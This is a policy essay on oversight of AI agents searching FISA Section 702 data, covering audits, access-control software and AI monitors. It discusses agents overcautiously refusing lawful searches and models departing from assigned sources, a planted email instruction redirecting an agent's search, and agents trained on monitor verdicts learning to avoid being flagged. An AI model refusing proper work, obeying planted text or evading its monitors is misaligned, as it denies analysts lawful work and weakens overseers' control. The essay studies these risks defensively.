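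An agency can suspend one analyst with little effect on its work, but that work could halt if it suspended a model that all its AI agents use. Officials would then be tempted to describe violations as minor. They would have less reason to do so if an older, tested version were ready to replace the suspended model.

Someone also has to answer for the decision to use the agent. The official who approved its deployment could be responsible for testing it and for acting on reports of violations. The FBI has taken a similar step to hold officials accountable for compliance by its human staff. Since October 2023, the heads of its field offices have had to meet at least twice a year to discuss FISA compliance, as part of an assessment that can affect their promotions and bonuses. The inspector general could not determine whether this had improved compliance. Penalties have to be proportionate, because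 an official punished for every violation might choose an agent that refuses almost every request.

### When an agent refuses proper searches

The threat of "FISA jail" does not apply to an agent, but developers can make one overcautious through training or strict instructions. No published study appears to report how often agents refuse lawful searches of intelligence data. The closest measurements are of models that followed their own judgment about what was responsible instead of doing the assigned task.

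*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source they have to work from. With what the study calls opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1 percent of its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then gave an answer that departed from it. On safety and social topics, the share was 96.7 percent. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful in 81.3 percent of cases.

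These models are now old, and departing from a source is different from refusing to search. Still, intelligence analysts often need to know exactly what a hostile source claims, even when the claim is false. The models' reasoning for departing from the source would look responsible to a reviewer who had not seen the original instruction. An agent's refusal to search for the Ohio number "to protect an American's privacy" could look responsible too, even if there were good evidence that a foreign service was recruiting the number's owner.

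The usual compliance rate would not reveal this problem, because it covers only searches that someone ran. In the invented test below, each agent receives 900 proper requests and 100 improper ones.

| | Cautious agent | Willing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Improper searches run | 1 | 5 |
| Proper searches refused | 180 (20%) | 18 (2%) |
| Compliance among searches run | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Both agents match the FBI's current compliance rate of over 99 percent. The cautious agent scores slightly higher than the other but refuses ten times as many proper searches. Which agent is better depends on how much harm comes from allowing an improper search compared with refusing a proper one, and the agency would have to decide that before choosing.

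Refusals in daily use would be easier to measure with agents than they have been with people. An analyst who decides not to search leaves no record, but software can log every request an agent declines, along with its stated reason for declining. A lawyer could then review a sample and send any wrongly declined requests back to be run.

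## Access rules enforced by software

When FBI employees choose to search Section 702 data, the search system requires them to state a purpose. If they select "evidence of a crime-only", the system will not run the search. Under a written ban alone, they could still run it and face the consequences, but the software prevents this as long as they state their purpose honestly.

Designers of AI agents have the same choice. They can state a rule in the agent's instructions, where the agent may lose track of it or reason its way around it. Or they can route the agent's searches through a separate program that blocks forbidden ones before they reach the database, whatever the agent has concluded.

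### The block on searches for evidence of a crime

From 2018, the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of searches about Americans that were run only to find evidence of a crime, in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. By September 2023 the FBI had never applied for such an order, according to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, although the government had reported a handful of searches that needed one. The rule relied on employees to recognize these searches and stop before reading the results.

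In April 2024, RISAA replaced that rule with a near-total ban on searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, and the FBI then built the ban into its software. Employees who opt in to searching Section 702 data see a reminder to consult a lawyer if they are looking only for evidence of a crime. If they select that purpose anyway, a message explains the ban and how to search the FBI's other FISA data instead.

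The statute has since lapsed, but the ban is also in the FBI's court-approved procedures. These apply it to searches about foreigners as well as Americans, although RISAA's wording left it unclear whether Congress intended that. Because the ban covers both, a user cannot get around the block by labelling an American's phone number as foreign.

The ban has exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or hand over in court cases. Even with a lawyer's approval, an ordinary user's account cannot run the search. Technical support staff run it and pass on the results. If an AI agent's account had the same limit, neither a clever argument nor an instruction planted in an email could enable it to run the search.

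These exceptions are no longer rare. The FBI ran 114 crime-only searches in 2024. In 2025 it ran 1,081 with U.S. person terms, or about three a day, though that figure may count repeated searches more than once. Published reports do not explain the increase, which could come from a few large court cases. NSD also found that two FBI users had mistakenly failed to label 30 approved searches for court cases as U.S. person queries.

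NSD officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the ban had effectively eliminated improper crime-only searches, once a common violation. The block probably contributed, but it checks only the purpose that the user selects. The burglary detective from the earlier example could falsely select foreign intelligence. The search for the Ohio number would still need written facts and a lawyer's approval because it concerns an American, but a person would have to notice that the selected purpose was false.

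Any block also needs an emergency override. The FBI's querying procedures (2025) let staff depart from the rules immediately to protect against a threat to human life if there is no time to change the rules. The FBI must record what it did, including the search terms, and report it. An agent should need a person's confirmation to use the override, as with the emergency exception to advance approval.

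### A search system that was hard to change

The FBI's software enforces other rules much more weakly. The form for a lawyer's approval is in a different system, so the user has to copy the approval details and the search term by hand and remember any limiters.

Better software could have prevented most of the 127 violations that NSD found among labelled U.S. person queries in the year after RISAA. A system that copied the approved term and limiters into the search could have prevented up to 49 typing errors and forgotten limiters. A system that checked the approval record could have detected the 49 searches without a lawyer's approval. These two groups make up 77 percent of the violations.

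FBI witnesses wanted the forms built into the main search system, along with a practice area where staff could try searches without touching real data. The inspector general reported that neither was feasible. Witnesses called the system "antiquated" and "brittle", and said that it was difficult to update for new legal requirements and that some changes were impossible.

Congress had also ordered a study of technology that could monitor the FBI's compliance in near-real time. The study concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce such monitoring within a year. As of October 2025, the FBI planned to replace the system but had no precise date for doing so. In April 2026, the oversight board's staff urged funding for an overhaul.

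An agency that gives AI agents access to an old database could avoid some of this trouble by putting the checks in a separate program. It could then update the rules without rebuilding the database, as long as every search had to pass through the program.

### The Query Assistant

The FBI's internal auditors took a similar approach with Query Assistant, their training tool for draft searches. They designed it to work alongside any search system, including the old system's replacement. It gives advice but does not block anything.

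The user enters the search's design, label, purpose and justification. The program detects terms that probably identify an American, such as a Social Security number or a US-based internet address, and prompts the user to confirm the label if it does not fit. It also compares the draft search with descriptions of past violations that the government reported to the FISC. It then gives the user a risk rating and an explanation, with links to the relevant rules.

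The FBI scheduled the launch for August 2025. No published report appears to confirm the launch or measure any effect on violations. When the inspector general reported in October 2025, the FBI could not yet assess whether the program would improve compliance.

Some FBI witnesses feared that the program would discourage searching even more, and one worried that users would abandon proper searches because of a high rating. This concern is reasonable because few searches fail the query standard. Suppose the program flagged 90 percent of the 68 searches that failed it in NSD's audit, and only 5 percent of the roughly 9,020 that met it. It would flag about 61 improper searches and 451 proper ones, so 88 percent of its warnings would be false alarms.

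A person who reads the explanation can dismiss a false alarm, but if an agency used the same score to block an agent's searches automatically, it would stop all 451 proper searches. Comparing drafts with past violations would also do little to catch a new kind of violation, such as the use of the participants filter before NSD identified the problem.

### Purpose as a label on the data

Computer scientists have long tried to build purpose rules into databases. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposes a design named after the oath in which doctors promise confidentiality. The database records what each kind of information may be used for, who may receive it and how long to keep it. Users must state a purpose with every query. The database checks whether the user may act for that purpose, then returns only the information that the purpose covers.

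Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, gave a precise rule for the comparison. They arrange purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes, A, and a list of prohibited purposes, P. A request has one declared purpose, p. The rule is:

allow the request if p is in A↓ and p is not in P↕

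Here A↓ means the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. P↕ means the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. It includes those above because a user could otherwise get around a ban by declaring a more general purpose.

Suppose "any purpose" is at the top of the tree, with "foreign intelligence" and "law enforcement" below it. "Counterintelligence" is a branch of foreign intelligence, and "evidence of a crime" is a branch of law enforcement. For messages to and from the Ohio number, the allowed list includes "foreign intelligence" and the prohibited list includes "evidence of a crime."

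An analyst requests the messages for counterintelligence. The database returns them because this purpose is below an allowed one and is neither above nor below the prohibited one. The detective then requests them as evidence of a crime. The database refuses because that purpose is prohibited, and because it is neither an allowed purpose nor below one. If the allowed list had contained "any purpose", the database would still have refused the detective because the purpose is prohibited.

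A dishonest detective could declare counterintelligence as the purpose instead, so Byun and Li's system also checks whether the user's role allows the declared purpose. This would stop a detective with no national security work, but not a counterintelligence analyst who is curious about a former partner. Agrawal and colleagues proposed adding a program that looks for queries whose results differ from the usual pattern for that user and purpose. This can give an auditor a reason to ask questions, but it cannot establish why the analyst ran the query.

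The rules for Section 702 data already resemble this model in places. Generally, only the NSA and CIA may receive and search raw data collected under the certification on drug trafficking. Only the NSA's procedures allow searches of raw data to vet foreigners who apply to travel to the United States, and special limits apply to sharing what those searches reveal about Americans. So the purpose of a search can determine both who may run it and how the results may be shared.

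The software could copy the purpose from the analyst's original task and attach it to every request the AI agent makes, so that the agent could not change it. But the search for the 40 members of Dan's running club would then also carry the label "counterintelligence", and the database would allow it, because the label identifies only a category of work and not whether a search helps with a particular case.

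### Permission rules for an agent's tools

A newer approach is to restrict the tool calls an agent can make. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the user's task and draft a policy, which is a list of permitted tool calls with conditions on their inputs. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy and blocks any that matches no rule. The agent then receives an error message and can try something else.

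For the Ohio number, the first policy might contain one rule:

allow search(term = the Ohio number, mailbox = the officer's, dates = March to June)

If the agent finds Dan's name in the results and tries to search for his email address, the software blocks the call. The policy can change, however. After each result, the language model may propose a new version, which a solver compares with the old one. A solver is a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together.

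If the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically, as when the search is limited to April. Adding Dan's address would be an expansion, which needs approval. A planted email could trick the model into proposing a bad permission, but because of this approval step, the model could not grant it.

Shi and colleagues tested the design on two benchmarks of attacks on agents. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. They report that the agents remained about as useful for ordinary tasks on both. These attacks try to make an agent do something the user did not want, so the results do not show how many improper searches the design would prevent when the agent itself misjudges a lead. The software would check those searches in the same way, but whether it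 blocked them would depend on the policy.

On AgentDojo, 6 percent of the policy updates needed approval. At that rate, an agent with one update per search and 8,640 searches a day would generate about 518 approval requests a day, which would take 43 hours to read at five minutes each. The share would probably be higher in intelligence work, where nearly every result contains another name to look up. An operator can set the system to deny all expansions, which would lose leads, or to approve them all, which would remove much of the protection.

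*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes what seems to be an earlier version of Progent. It warns that planted text could cause a policy update to loosen restrictions. The solver and the approval step now address that problem, but two other objections still apply.

The protection depends on a correct and complete policy. If a rule permitted a search for any term in any mailbox, every search would pass the software's check and the rule would protect nobody. The software also checks only the agent's tool calls, not the text it writes. If the agent has properly read a message about the illness of the phone owner's sister, the search policy would not stop it from mentioning the illness in its answer.

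### Planning without reading the data

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), protects an agent's plan from the text the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One writes a plan from the user's request, while the other reads the untrusted data and has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

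Suppose the analyst asks who arranged the meeting between the officer and the phone's owner, and what else that person wrote to the officer. The planning model writes three steps: fetch the messages between the officer and the owner, have the reading model find the name of whoever arranged the meeting, and search the officer's mailbox for that name.

If one of the messages contains the planted sentence "Now search for the senator", the reading model cannot act on it. The sentence could still cause the model to return the senator's name as the answer to the second step. But the program would have a record that the name came from an intercepted message, and its policy could require a lawyer to review any search term that identifies an American and comes from such a message. Without that requirement, separating the two models would not stop the wrong name from reaching the search.

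According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all planted-instruction attacks on AgentDojo while agents completed a comparable share of their tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues' revised paper puts that share at 77 percent, against 84 percent for an unprotected agent, a fairly small reduction on this benchmark.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits the tools and systems an agent can reach. If a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still email secrets to an attacker. CaMeL can block that email because it also tracks where the contents came from. This tracking could also supply the source records that purges require.

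The same paper points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, some features of which make it hard to prove before a plan runs that information cannot leak. The paper suggests a stricter language that would allow such checks in advance.

Intelligence analysts often choose their next search after reading the results of the last one. A plan written beforehand can include a step to look up whoever arranged the meeting, but not a step for a lead that nobody expected. Holding the agent to that plan would prevent the drift from the phone's owner to Dan's running club, but the analyst would have to request a new plan whenever something surprising turned up. Progent's policy updates are more flexible, but somebody has to review those that expand the agent's permissions.

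### Which parts of the query standard software can check

Software can check the label, the approval and each part of the query standard, but only partly.

| Requirement | What software can settle | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized purpose | Whether the declared purpose is on the allowed list and open to this user | Whether it is the real purpose |
| Factual basis | Whether the request cites a record, and whether the agent had read it | Whether the facts make foreign intelligence reasonably likely |
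| Tailoring | Whether the term, dates and other limiters match the approved ones | Whether the approved search is narrow enough |
| U.S. person label | Whether a term has a typically American form or matches a known American | Who is behind an unfamiliar address or a description |
| Approval | Whether an authorized person approved this search and the approval is still valid | Whether that person should have approved it |

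Software can also limit how many searches an agent runs for any one reason. The right number varies by case, so the limit works best as a point where the agent must stop and a person reviews the task.

The FBI's past violations show roughly which improper searches such checks would stop. Software could have stopped the 2022 search for a U.S. senator by rejecting any surname entered without another term to narrow the search. A cap on the number of searches run under a single justification would have interrupted the batch job on 19,000 campaign donors. But the search using a state judge's Social Security number would have passed both checks. Someone would have had to assess the facts to recognize that they did not justify that search.

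In most of the 18 U.S. person queries that NSD faulted for insufficient facts, the FBI could not adequately connect the search term to a person under investigation, or that person to a foreign power. Software could require an AI agent to cite a record for each connection and refuse any request that left one out. A person would still have to decide whether a single phone call to a foreign officer was enough to connect someone to a foreign power.

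## How to audit searches and what audits miss

Software can block a search with an unapproved term, but a person has to judge whether the facts justified using an approved one. For FBI searches, a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) usually makes that judgment afterwards. NSD's results are the main evidence that FBI searching has improved, so it matters how NSD gets them and which searches it leaves out.

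### A year of labelled searches

NSD has no direct access to the FBI's databases. Each week the FBI sends NSD logs of the previous week's searches, including the search term, the date, the user and the written reason. If something is unclear, NSD asks the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing (OIA) for more records or emails the user. The FISC's rules require the government to disclose every violation it discovers.

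From 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025, the first year under RISAA, NSD reviewed about 9,089 searches that users had labelled as U.S. person queries. It found 127 violations, so 98.6 percent of the searches were compliant. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General breaks them down as follows:

| Problem | Searches |
|---|---|
| Failed the query standard: typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Failed the query standard: missing limiter or overly broad term | 13 |
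| Failed the query standard: too few facts | 18 |
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| Inadequate written reason | 3 |
| Sensitive search without a valid approval | 9 |

The rows add up to 129, so two searches probably appear twice. The first three rows contain the 68 searches that failed the query standard itself; the other 99.3 percent met it. A typing error counts as a failure of the standard because the user had no facts to justify searching for the mistyped number.

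FBI field offices reported only four other improper searches on their own initiative. They may have seen no need to report more, since NSD would read every labelled search anyway. Still, an agency that relied on its staff to report their own mistakes would probably learn of very few.

The inspector general relied on NSD's legal judgments, so the review does not test whether those judgments were correct or whether NSD overlooked any violations. A later court ruling can also change the numbers by changing what counts as a violation.

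### Why older rates are hard to compare

OIA audited two earlier samples, which included searches of data collected under other parts of FISA:

| Period | Searches in the sample | Met the query standard |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,159 | 82% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | 558 | 96% |

If OIA drew both samples at random and the searches were independent, each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. Between the two periods, the FBI made users opt in to searching Section 702 data and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. These changes probably account for much of the improvement. But NSD staff told the inspector general that OIA's auditors had also become better at applying the standard by the second audit, which may explain some of the difference.

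Counting rules also affect the violation rate. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one improper term makes every search in a batch job noncompliant. Suppose an office runs 1,000 searches and two of them are improper. The violation rate is 0.2 percent if all the searches were run separately, but 5 percent if the two improper ones were in the same batch of 50, because all 50 count as violations. Rates from years with many large batches can therefore exaggerate how many individual searches lacked a good reason.

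A single employee can also distort a rate. From December 2023 through May 2024, 5.29 percent of the FBI searches in the official assessment broke the rules, largely because one analyst had misunderstood them. Without that analyst's errors, the rate would have been 1.61 percent.

Before RISAA, NSD usually visited 20 to 30 field offices a year and read about 90 days of searches at each. It prioritized large offices, so some small ones went four years between audits. The pandemic also reduced the number of visits. In 2023 the FISC called the results "encouraging" but warned that serious violations could have gone undetected, because NSD had examined only a fraction of the searches.

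Even so, the improvement is very probably real. NSD has reviewed every batch job since RISAA passed in 2024, so it would probably have noticed another search of 19,000 campaign donors. But we can't use the older samples to measure precisely how far the violation rate fell.

### Searches outside the full review

NSD's full review relies on the user's label, so if a user marks an American's phone number as foreign, the search is not among the 9,089. Most of the more than 60,000 labelling errors that NSD found in 2021 were of this kind. In 2022 and 2023, most labelling errors were foreign terms marked as American. Those errors make the statistics less accurate but give the search more protection than it needs.

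To find undermarks, auditors have to read searches labelled as foreign. NSD reads only samples of these:

| Sample | Searches | Violations | Undermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from across the FBI, May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 field offices and one headquarters division, after RISAA to January 2025 | 10,667 | 149 | 64 |

The undermarks make up 0.6 percent of the two samples combined. In 57 of the 64 undermarks in the larger sample, the user had also failed to get a lawyer's approval. One wrong label can therefore remove both the lawyer's approval before the search and the full review after it.

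The random sample better represents the whole FBI, but it contains only two undermarks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4 percent. The larger sample covers only some offices, and one user with outdated guidance produced more than half of its undermarks.

No published report appears to give the total number of FBI searches labelled as foreign, which is needed to estimate how many searches for Americans went unreviewed. At an undermark rate of 0.6 percent, a hypothetical total of 100,000 a year would include about 600 unreviewed searches for Americans, and a hypothetical total of one million would include about 6,000, or two-thirds of the number that received the full review.

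Auditors can also lack the logs of an entire system. FBI staff run a small share of their Section 702 searches in a second database, and OIA did not receive that database's logs until March 2025. By then OIA had been auditing what it considered all U.S. person queries for almost a year. NSD, which also reviews these searches, obtains logs from both systems.

The participants filter, which let users pick out the messages of people in contact with a target, left no log entries. According to the oversight board's staff, the FBI had used it since 2014. Auditors therefore missed it for about ten years, until NSD's lawyers noticed it while watching FBI staff work.

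### The dispute over the compliance rate

The oversight board's staff conclude that the reforms "appear to be working". They consider the filter's privacy risks minimal because users had almost always retrieved its results already. They also cite an FBI report covering June 2023 to November 2024, in which every improper search under review was connected to an FBI investigation. This is good evidence that most of the detected violations were mistakes, although the FBI was reporting on its own employees. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, welcomes the staff's account as demystifying the debate over the filter.

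The Brennan Center argues that the reported improvement "cannot be taken at face value" because nobody audited searches run with the filter. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) accepts that official findings suggest a lower violation rate but calls the untracked searches "an enormous caveat". If press accounts of the secret March 2026 ruling are right, the 2025 figures are also incomplete because of similar tools.

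The two sides emphasize different rules, so they disagree less about the facts than it seems. Suppose FBI staff had used the filter for 18,000 searches about Americans in the year that NSD audited, and 95 percent of them met the query standard. Counting the labelled searches too, about 96 percent of the total would have met the standard. But the filter did not prompt staff to get approval or write down a reason, so essentially all 18,000 searches would have broken the rules requiring those steps. Only about 33 percent of the total would have complied with every rule.

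Both assumptions are invented, but they show that the FBI could have had a good reason for most searches and still have broken the procedural rules on a large scale. The 98.6 percent figure is sound for labelled searches, but it doesn't cover all FBI searches about Americans, and supporters of the program should stop using it as if it did.

Outsiders have had to go to court for more information. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, has been suing since October 2024 for records of FBI violations from June 2023 to August 2024. EPIC is suing for the March 2026 opinion, which it says describes "major compliance problems".

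### How independent the auditors are

Attorney General William Barr authorized OIA in 2020 to give the FBI its own auditors under a senior official, an Assistant Director. The office has never been fully staffed. During the inspector general's review, OIA's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen positions vacant. OIA had chosen candidates for some of the jobs when a federal hiring freeze began in January 2025.

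In March 2025 the FBI told OIA's employees that the office would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its Assistant Director. The Assistant Director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. OIA staff told the inspector general that their mission had not changed, and the oversight board's staff later counted seven auditors. But a section chief probably has less power than an Assistant Director to challenge a field office or defend the auditors' budget.

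NSD is independent of the FBI but belongs to the same department. It represents the government before the FISC, where it asks for approval of the search rules and reports FBI violations of them. These roles can conflict, although NSD also needs the court to trust it. Its record is fairly reassuring, since it found and reported many of the worst violations, including those involving the filter.

RISAA required the Justice Department to audit every labelled search, but that requirement lasted until 20 April 2026 at the latest. The inspector general recommended that NSD continue the audits after that date, and the FBI promised to keep working with NSD on such reviews. No published report appears to confirm that NSD has continued to audit every labelled search.

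The inspector general is more independent than NSD but cannot force the FBI to accept a recommendation. For example, it asked the FBI to record every request for the Deputy Director's approval of a sensitive search, including denied requests. The FBI objected that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

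The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a different weakness. It had a quorum when its members approved the latest Section 702 project in December 2024, but had lost it by publication in April 2026. The title page lists one member, Beth Williams. The report therefore presents the staff's analysis, on which the board never voted. The staff had access to classified information, and the lack of a vote does not make their facts wrong, but a full board could have debated the conclusions and published any disagreement.

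### Using two audits to find missed violations

Both NSD and OIA review every labelled U.S. person query. The inspector general considers this largely duplicative and wants OIA to concentrate on areas that NSD does not cover. That would save time and spare FBI staff some repeated questions. However, by comparing two independent audits of the same searches, reviewers can estimate how many violations both auditors missed.

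Suppose the first auditor finds A violations, the second finds B, and C of them appear on both lists. The second auditor has caught a share C/A of the violations that the first one found. If the second auditor is equally good at finding the rest, the total is about:

total violations ≈ A × B / C

For example, if NSD found 120 violations, OIA found 100, and 90 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 120 × 100 / 90, or about 133. Together they would have found 130, leaving about three that neither found.

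The FBI's audits cannot support this calculation because the auditors share their work. NSD staff consult OIA's worksheet before they contact a user, and the inspector general found that it could often be hard to tell who had identified a violation. The auditors could fix this by reviewing the same few hundred searches separately and comparing their findings only at the end.

Even then, the estimate would cover only violations that appear in the logs. It would also be too low if both auditors tended to overlook the same kind of mistake, a particular danger with AI auditors because two copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes.

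### How many searches to sample

The FBI ran 2.96 million U.S. person queries in 2021, its peak year. At a violation rate of 1.4 percent, about 41,000 of those queries would be violations. Even a low rate can produce many violations when the volume is high, and 100 AI agents that each ran a search every ten seconds would reach 2.96 million searches in about three and a half days.

Auditors who spent five minutes on each search would need about 247,000 hours to read them all, or well over a century of work for one person, so they would have to rely on samples.

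Suppose an auditor checks n searches, chosen at random, and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Searches checked, with no violations | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations that could remain in 2.96 million searches |
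|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 300 |

The sample does not have to grow with the number of searches. A random sample of 3,000 searches with no errors supports the same upper limit on the error rate whether the agents ran three million searches or 300 million. But this assumes that errors are independent, so auditors should spread the sample over many different tasks and prompts.

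Random samples often miss rare violations, which may be the most serious ones. Suppose 50 of a million searches improperly target politicians. A random sample of 3,000 searches has a 14 percent chance of including any of them. Auditors therefore also need to choose some searches by risk. They should keep those results separate from the random sample, because combining them would make the overall violation rate look too high.

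### When most alarms are false

An agency could also have a monitor check every search. A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones for a person to review.

Suppose agents run a million searches, and 5,000 of them (0.5 percent) are improper. The monitor catches 90 percent of the improper searches, producing 4,500 correct alarms. It also flags 1 percent of the 995,000 proper searches, which adds 9,950 false alarms. The reviewers receive 14,450 alarms, and only 31 percent of them are correct.

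If the agents improve and the monitor stays the same, a larger share of the alarms will be false:

| Improper searches per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |

In the last row, a reviewer would dismiss about 22 false alarms for every real violation, and might easily dismiss the real one too. An agency with a good agent should plan for this problem, for example by rotating reviewers and checking some of their decisions.

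In the middle row, the monitor also misses 500 improper searches among about 985,000 unflagged searches. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged searches would contain only one or two of them, so auditors would have trouble using it to estimate how many improper searches the monitor misses.

A better method is to plant test cases. Testers could add 200 improper searches for invented people, with invented messages in the database, and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180, its catch rate is 90 percent, with a margin of error of about four points. Auditors can then divide the 4,500 confirmed violations by 0.9 to estimate a total of 5,000.

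The estimate is accurate only if the monitor catches planted searches at the same rate as real ones. If it catches 90 percent of the planted searches but only 60 percent of the real ones, the true total is 7,500. Testers should therefore include subtle cases, such as the search for Dan's running club, where each step looked like a reasonable follow-up to the one before. They should also send some planted cases to the human reviewers. The same method could measure how many violations NSD's lawyers overlook, which no published report appears to do.

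### What is known about AI monitors

AI reviewers do well on some clear-cut tasks. In Vaid's programming experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Language models can also notice violations that simpler checks miss, as one did in *ScopeBench*. Neither result shows how well a monitor would judge whether there were enough facts to justify an intelligence search.

Evidence from monitors in daily use is less encouraging. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods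 would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Catastrophic risk is much broader than improper searches, but an intelligence agency's auditors would likewise need access to failures that the agency would rather not publish.

Some monitors use information from inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are workable, and that the company runs monitors based on them in production. The interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

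Such a tool might one day help auditors check an agent's purpose. If an agent wrote that it was searching for evidence of recruitment while its internal activity suggested it was looking for information about the owner's family, an auditor would have a reason to look more closely. No published study appears to have tested this on searches of sensitive data. For now, an agency should treat the lack of a flag as weak evidence that a search was proper, and keep checking unflagged searches.

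### A monitoring scheme for agents

Each of these methods catches problems that others miss, so an agency would need several of them. The table below gives a possible plan for a million searches, assuming the same monitor as before and five minutes of human work per item. The risk-based group could include searches for politicians and journalists, emergency searches, and tasks with unusually many search terms.

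| What people review | Number | Main use | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all searches | 3,000 | Estimate the violation rate | 250 |
| Random sample of searches labelled foreign | 3,000 | Find undermarks | 250 |
| Searches chosen by risk | 2,000 | Find rare, serious violations | 167 |
| The monitor's alarms | 14,450 | Find more common violations | 1,204 |
| Planted test cases | 200 | Measure what the monitor and reviewers miss | 17 |

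The total is about 1,890 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Reading all million searches would take more than 83,000 hours.

At full speed, however, 100 agents would run a million searches in about 28 hours and about 26 million in 30 days. The random samples could stay the same size all month, but the searches would produce some 375,000 alarms, enough to keep about 200 people busy full time.

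A second monitor could filter the alarms first. If it kept 90 percent of the correct alarms and removed 90 percent of the false ones, about 5,000 alarms per million searches would remain, and 80 percent would be correct. But the two monitors together would catch 81 percent of improper searches, down from 90 percent with one. The calculation also assumes that their errors are independent, which is optimistic if they run on similar models. Limiting agents to the number of searches that people can properly oversee would be simpler and, at least at first, safer.

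All of this requires complete logs. Auditors should regularly compare the query log with the software's own list of the messages each agent received. They should also follow a few whole tasks from the analyst's request to the final report, with the system's developers present to answer questions. Following tasks this way is the closest equivalent to how NSD's lawyers found the participants filter, and it would also reveal a task that had drifted from its original purpose.

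The agency should not train the agents on the monitor's verdicts. Otherwise the agents might learn to avoid being flagged rather than to avoid improper searches, much as the model in Google's training experiment learned to write less about its shortcuts.

Someone outside the agency should choose the auditors and receive their findings directly. US law already lets the FISC appoint independent advisers on technical as well as legal questions. The court could ask such an adviser to plant test cases and inspect the raw logs before approving AI agents for use on Section 702 data. This would be a larger job than advisers normally do, and Congress might have to provide staff and money for it.

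The agency, the developers and any company that supplies the model should have a duty to report problems, including suspected ones, because a developer may notice an odd search tool long before anyone decides whether using it breaks the law. Public reports should give the number of searches behind each violation rate, the rules for counting them, and the share of planted cases that the monitor caught.

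The time between audits also matters, because an agent searching every ten seconds could run more than 60,000 searches before a weekly audit began. The inspector general notes that in 2023 the oversight board recommended that the FBI explore automated review and machine learning to supplement its manual audits. The study of near-real-time monitoring, which reached Congress in July 2025, found that the FBI could not introduce such monitoring within a year. The study's full text does not appear to be public.

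The FBI has dashboards, called Navigator tools, that give its lawyers and managers data on searches in near-real time, but people still have to notice problems themselves. For agents, the software should also pause a task automatically after a serious alarm, such as one triggered by an unapproved search for a politician. A false alarm would delay one task until a person reviewed it, but a missed alarm could let the agent repeat the same mistake thousands of times before the next weekly review.
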